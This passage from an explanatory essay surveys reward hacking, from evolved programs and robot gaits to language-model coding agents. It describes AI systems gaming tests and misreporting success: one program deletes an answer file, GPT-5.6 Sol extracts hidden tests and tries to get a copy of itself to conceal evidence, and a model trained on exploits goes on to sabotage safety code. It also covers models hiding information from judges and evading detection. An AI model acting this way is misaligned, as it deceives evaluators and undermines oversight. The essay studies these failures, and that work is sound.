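He gives a similar example from GenProg's first trials, on a web server with a security hole in the feature that accepts data from visitors. The server had five tests, and GenProg passed them all by removing the feature. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced a good repair.

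In another project, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted that file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues report that the deletion also gave every other program in the population a perfect score, including broken ones. The program went beyond exploiting a gap in the tests by changing the evidence they relied on. Preventing this would have required keeping the file out of the program's reach rather than adding more tests of the same kind.

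Weimer recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any given test. These questions take little effort to answer, and the first would have revealed the flaw in the sorting test.

Researchers may not always notice and fix failures like those in the GenProg anecdotes. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the repairs that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar systems, and found the overwhelming majority incorrect. Most had been accepted without producing the right outputs on the tests, because the software that evaluated them contained errors. Wrong repairs therefore don't always exploit thin tests, but counting passed tests had greatly overstated the success of all three systems. In a retrospective, *The Evolution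 of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) defend GenProg as proof that a program can generate useful repairs for real bugs. A few good repairs are enough to prove that, so both assessments can be correct.

A proxy reward may also measure the output for too short a time. Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit board as an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The algorithm rewarded any output that seemed stable over a two-millisecond sample. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was using the board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

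Researchers used CycleGAN, a method for converting images from one style to another, to train networks to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. The map had to look like a map, and the reconstructed photograph had to match the original. A plain map can't hold every detail of a photograph, so the networks met both requirements by hiding the missing details in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see. A group of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

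Some rewards measure the intended result correctly but leave out harmful side effects. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller to keep the hot plasma inside a fusion reactor stable. It succeeded on the real machine, but it used magnetic coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. Nobody had thought to forbid this, probably because no human engineer would have used the coils that way. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and the team successfully retrained the controller without those coils.

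### When foundation models play and judge

Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, large models trained on very broad data, "supercharge" these failures. This is somewhat surprising, because such models have absorbed a great deal of human common sense.

Their strongest example comes from NetHack, the dungeon game in which earlier agents stayed on the first levels to collect points. Klissarov and colleagues built a reward from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress, then trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, more than any earlier method, but mostly without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changed at each step. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for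 success counted this as finding it.

Earlier learning algorithms had not found this trick. Klissarov's team suspected that the language model's guidance made the agent explore more deeply, which would fit the idea that better search finds rarer exploits. They didn't test that explanation separately.

The evidence from Minecraft is more mixed. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to obtain particular items, rewarding it when one appeared in its inventory. A player can make an item appear there without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The agent learned to do this and collected the reward for a crafting table that it couldn't use. Without a real table it couldn't make a pickaxe, so it also missed the rewards for everything that requires one.

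A version of the agent that had concentrated on the first few minutes of human play avoided this failure. The researchers think that it already knew how to craft basic items properly, and so reached the later rewards often enough that the false table wasn't worthwhile. Knowledge of human behaviour can therefore steer an agent away from a shortcut if it covers the right part of the task. The starting policy helped some walking robots in the same way.

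In other cases, the judge is a language model. ACES, a system that collects varied programming puzzles, uses one language model to write a puzzle for a requested set of skills and a second to read the code and label the skills it requires. In a trial that began with only three puzzles, the first model wrote simple, unrelated code with a comment at the top stating that the code needed the requested skills. The second model copied this claim into its label, and the collection filled up with puzzles that only looked varied. The developers solved this by removing the comments from the code shown to the second model.

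Dharna and colleagues may read too much into the first model's behaviour when they describe it as lying. The request already named the skills, so a comment that merely repeated them would have had the same effect.

Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, using a reward model to estimate how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the reward model also failed on them, marking harmless answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced it with a judge that compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, which was harder to exploit.

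In an earlier accident, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT model too long against a network that scored how positive a text sounded. The model steered every story to a wedding party, however the story began. At least once, it ended the story and began a new one about a wedding. Christiano guessed that a weak predictor of sentiment is more certain about weddings than about other happy events, and that a wedding therefore gives the highest score from any starting point.

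These cases show that broad knowledge doesn't prevent reward hacking. The stronger claim, that foundation models "supercharge" it, would require comparing how often agents with and without a foundation model exploit the same reward. The NetHack result comes closest, but it is one exploit in one task.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Coding agents are language models that write and run programs to complete a task. Developers usually reward and evaluate them with automatic tests, so like GenProg, they can pass the tests without doing the intended task. They can also read the files around a task, form a plan and write code solely to find out what the tests check.

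METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, met this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy the task disallows.

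In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

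| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's normal practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest and is extrapolated far beyond the tasks in the set, which last a day at most. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no exploit.

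To judge the model's real ability, METR relied instead on results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. This evidence suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. The 270-hour figure alone would have led readers to a very different conclusion, much as Krčah's tenfold improvement in jumping looked like success until he watched the creatures.

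METR's finding covers only the cheating it detected, and METR believes the wording of the tasks and of the agent's general instructions affects how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, but says this review didn't change its conclusions.

Unlike the walking robots, the model in METR's tests was not being trained, so it could not learn from the score. Its cheating shows what it does when it can exploit a test, but not which reward, if any, taught it to do so. Controlled training experiments, such as those in which Egashira's team planted errors in a verifier, make reinforcement learning a plausible cause, but they can't establish that it caused the cheating in a particular commercial model.

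### Acting against an intention the model can describe

A walking policy gets information about the designer's intention only through the reward, so it can't represent what the designer means by good walking. If it lies on its back to collect the reward for air time, it has no information that the designer wanted something else.

A language model, by contrast, receives instructions that describe the task in words, and its training data contain many examples of what people expect from working software. It can often identify which solutions a user would reject. A coding agent that exploits a test may therefore represent the designer's intention correctly and still act against it.

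Some of the best evidence comes from an earlier METR post, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a program faster. Instead, it found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. When METR asked whether such a solution matched what the user wanted, o3 answered that it didn't.

The 2026 evaluation also found signs of concealment. METR lists hiding misbehaviour as one of GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable tendencies, and the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR saw the model reason extensively about the evaluation it was in. When an agent hides something, the natural interpretation is that it recognises someone would object.

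A policy can mislead a judge without representing anything about the judge. The robot hand in front of the camera did this because training favoured whatever looked right on the screen. A language model could learn to hide its exploits in the same way if training penalises visible exploits more often than hidden ones.

Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Its answer shows only that it can recognise the user's intention when asked, and it may not have used that knowledge when it chose the exploit. A model's written reasoning is better evidence, since it comes before the act, but Dharna and colleagues caution that a network can compute things that never appear in its text. Some instructions are also ambiguous. A model told to "get the highest score you can" may have reason to think that any strategy is allowed, unless the task explicitly rules out the one it used.

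*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, gives stronger evidence that it matters how a model interprets an exploit. The researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. For example, it cooperated with malicious requests and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

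In another version, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still learned to exploit them, but its bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. If the model had learned only a mechanical trick for passing tests, it should have behaved much the same in both versions. The same experiment can't be run on a walking robot, because the robot can't be told that lying on its back is acceptable.

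The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because Anthropic's researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks they knew to be vulnerable. It also doesn't prove that the model represented the designer's intention at each step. But it does show that training on an exploit can change behaviour well outside the original task, which makes a flawed test a more serious problem than a flawed reward for a simulated robot.

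A model that can represent what its developers look for also makes the results of their checks harder to interpret. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and that OpenAI had chosen not to train against the model's written reasoning, which would have rewarded it for hiding its plans. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says tests before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

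## Repairs to the reward and what they leave open

A designer who discovers an exploit can change which behaviour earns the most reward, restrict which behaviours the robot may use, or change how training reaches the best policy. Krčah did the first when he replaced his jump measure. The height limit on the simulated humanoid did the second by ending any episode in which it lay down. Starting a jumping robot in mid-air changed only how it learned, because a good jump earned the same reward as before.

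A repair has to match the fault. The robot Digit stopped hopping after a change to its exploration noise, so its reward did not need to change. A robot rewarded at a fixed rate for raised feet scores highest lying on its back, so it needs a different reward or a rule against lying down. Early stopping and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar states can keep a robot away from such an exploit, but they do not correct the reward.

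### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They gave it a shaping reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point.

Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. After 17 laps the circling agent has earned more, and it can continue. Riding straight earns about three times as much per metre, though, so an agent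 that discounts future reward heavily might still prefer it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to the form of the shaping reward. Their repair starts with a potential Φ, a number for every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

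Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, compares the two kinds of bonus on a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If every step towards the goal also earns 3 points, the agent gains 1 point by going one step forward and one step back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 points per position, the agent loses those 3 points when it steps back. The round trip then loses 2 points overall, as it would with no bonus.

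The same cancellation works for any path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is bounded and the episode goes on indefinitely, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the order of all policies stays the same, including the suboptimal ones. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped reward and the original are equivalent.

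Ng and colleagues prove the result through the value of each action, which is the return from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s):

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The best action in each state therefore stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some task, so a designer needs to know more about the task to justify such a change.

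When an episode ends early, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, so designers usually give every end state a potential of zero. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, a bicycle that starts 1,000 metres away and crashes at 400 metres gets 600 points for its progress and another 400 for crashing. A bicycle that reaches the goal also gets 1,000 points of shaping reward, so crashing has no advantage. A designer who removes the final 400 points because they look wrong loses the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

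Since the best policy doesn't change, the benefit must come from faster learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. It gives the best action an expected reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent can choose well by looking one step ahead. Designers rarely know these values, but a rough estimate can help. In a grid where each move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated each state's value as minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

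Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that stores a value for each action makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potential added to its stored values, so this kind of shaping works like a better first guess at those values.

### Potential-based rewards on a running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a simulated MIT Humanoid. They used PPO to train it to run, with a baseline reward for following speed and turning commands and penalties for effort and rough motion. They added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 60 centimetres, and even, straight legs. One version included these terms directly in the reward at every step, and another turned each into a potential.

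All three versions reached similar baseline rewards within 1,000 updates. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but its ten runs varied less, with a variance of 0.95 against 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the baseline alone. Its performance also held up far better when the researchers varied each shaping weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With a large direct weight, the robot ran less well because it was satisfying the shaping term. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

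The robots trained on the baseline reward alone turned their legs inwards. Jeon and colleagues suspect that this stance helped them avoid falling early in training and then persisted, although it made fast turns worse. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. The policy trained with potential-based shaping also earned slightly more baseline reward, so the inward stance looks like a local optimum, a kind of fault that changing the path of training can repair.

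The experiment didn't quite test the theorem, however. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount inside the potential term, so they set γ to 1 there while PPO continued to discount at 0.99. In an episode that doesn't end early, the shaping rewards then add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The second part is a direct reward at 1 per cent of its usual weight. That is enough to change the best policy in principle, but multiplying the weight by ten still raises it to only a tenth of a direct reward. This probably explains part of the method's tolerance for badly chosen weights. The robots' average heights fit this explanation. With direct shaping, the body averaged 59.6 centimetres, almost exactly the target, while with the potential it averaged 63.9.

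### When the main reward is wrong

Suppose a designer replaces the flat reward for raised feet with a potential equal to the number of feet in the air. A robot that rolls onto its back gains almost 4 points as its feet leave the ground, then loses 0.04 points at every step while it holds them there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total is exactly zero. This removes the exploit, but a good trot also gains nothing from the term over an episode.

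Designers add a reward for air time to change which policy is best. A potential-based reward can't do this, so if shuffling was the best policy before one was added, it still is.

Potential-based shaping would also fail to stop the boat from circling in the lagoon. A bonus derived from a potential for progress around the course would shift the returns from circling and from finishing by the same amount, so circling would still earn more. The bonus would create no new loops, but the original loop came from the game's own score, so a designer has to replace the score or forbid the loop.

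### Breaking a limit costs future reward

Constraints forbid a behaviour outright. An ordinary penalty only subtracts from the reward, so a robot can still break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Rudin and colleagues' penalty for knee contact, for example, was far too small to outweigh a flat reward for raised feet.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, make a robot that breaks a limit lose part of all its future reward. At each step, their method measures how far the robot exceeds each limit and computes

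$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{\text{excess}_i}{\text{largest recent excess}_i},\,1\right)$$

It then multiplies the reward for that step and every later one by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. The simulation continues, so the robot can learn to recover. For hard constraints, such as no contact between the knees or base and the ground, p is 1. For the others, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

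Even the smaller values of p greatly reduce the return from an exploit. A robot that exceeds a soft limit at every step by the recent maximum keeps about 16 per cent of its return when p is 0.05 and 3 per cent when p is 0.25. At the higher value, the exploit would have to earn more than 30 times as much reward per step to be worthwhile. A robot that lies on its back or crawls on its knees breaks a hard limit and loses almost all of its return. One weakness is that a few extreme violations reduce the penalty for milder ones, because the method divides by the largest recent excess.

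Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. Some were style rules, such as limits on foot air time and on the number of feet on the ground, which they applied only on flat terrain. In simulation on flat ground, the robot broke its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for a more complicated constraint method, and earned 15 per cent more reward. When they made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing. They attributed this to strict enforcement hindering exploration. A baseline that cancelled all future reward after any violation also failed, perhaps because an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

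The real robot was tested on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts when the style rules were enforced everywhere, and in 79 per cent when they were switched off on rough ground. Climbing requires the body to tilt, which the style rules for tidy walking forbid.

The robot behind the 79 per cent figure also found another easy solution. It often refused to climb the stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of those attempts. Refusing loses some of the reward for speed but avoids the risk of breaking a limit. When the researchers added a constraint to follow the commanded speed, success on the sideways stairs rose to 85 per cent, but the robot broke its torque limit more than three times as often across the course.

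The method also assumes that rewards are never negative. If a robot's expected future reward is negative, it benefits from violating a constraint, because the violation cancels that reward. Rudin and colleagues' air-time formula, as printed, gave a trotting robot a negative total, so combining it with these constraints would encourage violations.

### Weights that change near the limit

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong wanted a robot to stay within its limits during training as well as afterwards, so that it could learn outside a simulator. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, describe a method called ROGER that adjusts the weights of the reward terms at every step. If Pᵢ is a cautious estimate of a penalty, such as the tilt of the body, and τᵢ is its limit, then

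$$\Delta = \min\!\Big(1,\ \sum_i (P_i/\tau_i)^2\Big)$$

The speed reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share the remaining Δ in proportion to (Pᵢ/τᵢ)². If a robot rolls to half its limit and incurs no other penalty, speed gets three-quarters of the weight and the roll penalty gets one-quarter. At the limit, speed has no weight, so going faster can't compensate for tilting further.

They tested the method on a simulated 60-kilogram Unitree B1, a four-legged robot, with limits on roll and pitch of about 10 degrees. The trained robot walked at 0.6 metres per second and broke a limit once in 50,000 steps. A carefully tuned fixed penalty and the best competing method also kept violations close to zero, but reached only about 0.3 metres per second. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong call this a 50 per cent improvement, although by their figures the speed about doubled. When trained on speed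 alone, the robot walked no faster and tilted by more than 30 degrees.

A physical B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It reached about 0.3 metres per second and stayed within its tilt limits, but it learned to take short steps and barely lift its feet. The researchers explain that longer, higher steps are more likely to tip the robot over while it is still trying random variations.

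This is close to the shuffle that air-time rewards are meant to prevent. Safe limits on tilt don't rule it out, and nothing in the reward favours lifting the feet. ROGER only balances the terms it receives, so it doesn't add a term for lifting them.

The safety result also depends on the robot. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the method increased distance by 20 per cent and cut torque by 57 per cent compared with the standard reward, but it couldn't guarantee that the hopper wouldn't fall. Small changes in a hopper's movement can have large effects, so the weights may adjust too late.

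### Clocks and recorded motion

If limits leave too much freedom, a designer can prescribe the gait. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, divide a repeating clock into a swing phase and a stance phase for each foot. The reward for one foot is

$$r_{\text{foot}} = -I_{\text{swing}}\cdot\text{force} \;-\; I_{\text{stance}}\cdot\text{speed}$$

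Each I is 1 during its phase and 0 otherwise, changing gradually between the two. The reward falls if a foot presses on the ground during its swing or moves during its stance. Shifting one foot's clock by half a cycle produces walking, and giving both feet the same clock produces hopping. The researchers trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, to walk, run, hop and skip in simulation, and the gaits also worked on the real robot.

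This reward penalises dragged feet, and two-footed hopping when the clock is set for walking. It also discourages hobbling with one leg tucked up, because the tucked foot moves with the body during its stance phase. But a foot held still in the air has neither force nor speed, so a robot lying motionless on its back would get a perfect score from the gait terms. Only the separate terms for speed and orientation would penalise it.

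A single policy trained for several gaits often stuttered instead of hopping, so the researchers added a penalty for having the feet far apart during a commanded hop. Policies trained only to hop didn't stutter, so the gait reward could produce hopping on its own, and the stuttering probably came from learning several gaits together.

Imitation is more restrictive. The designer records a person or animal, or computes a suitable motion, and rewards the robot for matching the joint positions in that motion at each moment. Lying down or shuffling scores badly. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a policy can overfit to the recording at the expense of the task. Siekmann and colleagues object that one recording contains only a small part of the variation a gait needs on uneven ground.

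Van Marum and colleagues extend this objection to clock-based rewards. After a push, a robot may have to take a quick step that no schedule includes, and it loses reward for doing so. At 50 time steps a second and a discount of 0.99 per time step, a recovery step that forfeits half a second of reward loses the robot 22 per cent of its expected discounted reward. If the recovery step always works and a fall ends the episode, the robot expects more reward by keeping to the schedule whenever its chance of falling without the recovery step is below 22 per cent.

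They tested this on the real Digit by pulling it with a weight on a rope for up to half a second. Their policy, trained with the single-foot-contact reward, withstood forward and backward pulls better than a clock-based one. Its results for sideways pulls were inconsistent, and it sometimes survived a strong pull after failing a weaker one. The clock-based policy came closer to the commanded speed, averaging 1.04 metres per second when told to walk at 1, while theirs averaged 1.13.

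Changing the pushes used in training produced the largest improvement. The original pushes reached 800 newtons for a fiftieth of a second, an impulse of at most 16 newton-seconds, while the pulls in the tests ranged from about 16 to 107 newton-seconds. A new policy trained with longer pushes and the same reward passed every test. The researchers didn't retrain the clock-based policy this way, so its weaker results may come partly from the lack of longer pushes in its training.

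A recording can also help by serving only as a starting point. Radosavovic and colleagues pretrained the robot Digit on recorded walking, then used reinforcement learning, during which the robot was free to depart from the recorded gait. If the reward favoured an exploit, this later training could also lead the robot away from good walking.

### Watching the robot, then patching again

The baseline humanoids that ran with their legs turned inwards had learning curves much like the others, and Jeon and colleagues noticed the fault by watching the policies. Watching works because a person can recognise bad walking without a formula for it, but it only covers the situations someone thinks to watch. The sideways weakness that Van Marum and colleagues found appeared only when they applied pulls of different strengths and durations.

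The designers built the reward in rounds, adding terms after watching partly trained policies, until it had twelve. Another fault then appeared on the real robot, which stamped its feet and used more energy than the manufacturer's controller. The designers plan to encourage softer landings in the next version. This would discourage stamping, but the robot could also land softly by barely lifting its feet.

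Each patch can disturb the earlier ones. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite a reward with 16 terms and 11 distinct settings, and estimate that adjusting one setting may take four more training runs. A low-effort precaution is to keep recordings of the intended gait and every exploit found so far, and score them all under the new reward before training. This would show whether a patch has made an old exploit score well again, but it can't reveal a new one, such as the somersault that appeared after Krčah changed the measure.

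### Rewards from language and vision models

A language model can do some of this work. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which GPT-4 reads a simulator's code and writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy scores best on a separate task measure, and gives GPT-4 the training statistics to help it write better candidates. On most of their tasks, the resulting policies scored higher than those trained on expert-written rewards.

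This process can remove exploits that lower the task measure. If a robot collects air-time reward while lying on its back and the task measure is forward speed, the system will discard that reward. But a person still writes the task measure, and the search optimises it across many rewards as well as many policies. If falling forward scores well on speed, the search will favour rewards that teach the robot to fall. Ma and colleagues also let a person describe what looked wrong with a running humanoid, and most viewers preferred the slower gait that resulted, so the task measure had left out something that people could see.

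A vision model can replace the task measure with a score for how the robot looks. It could reject a robot lying on its back even if nobody had written a rule against that. CLIP scored the kneeling humanoids this way. However, the robot hand fooled human judges by hovering between the camera and the object, and a vision model using the same camera would have no better information. Adding contact sensors would expose that trick, and the camera would still show a robot on its back, so using both makes each exploit harder. The robot could still earn reward for any behaviour that looks right and satisfies the sensors.
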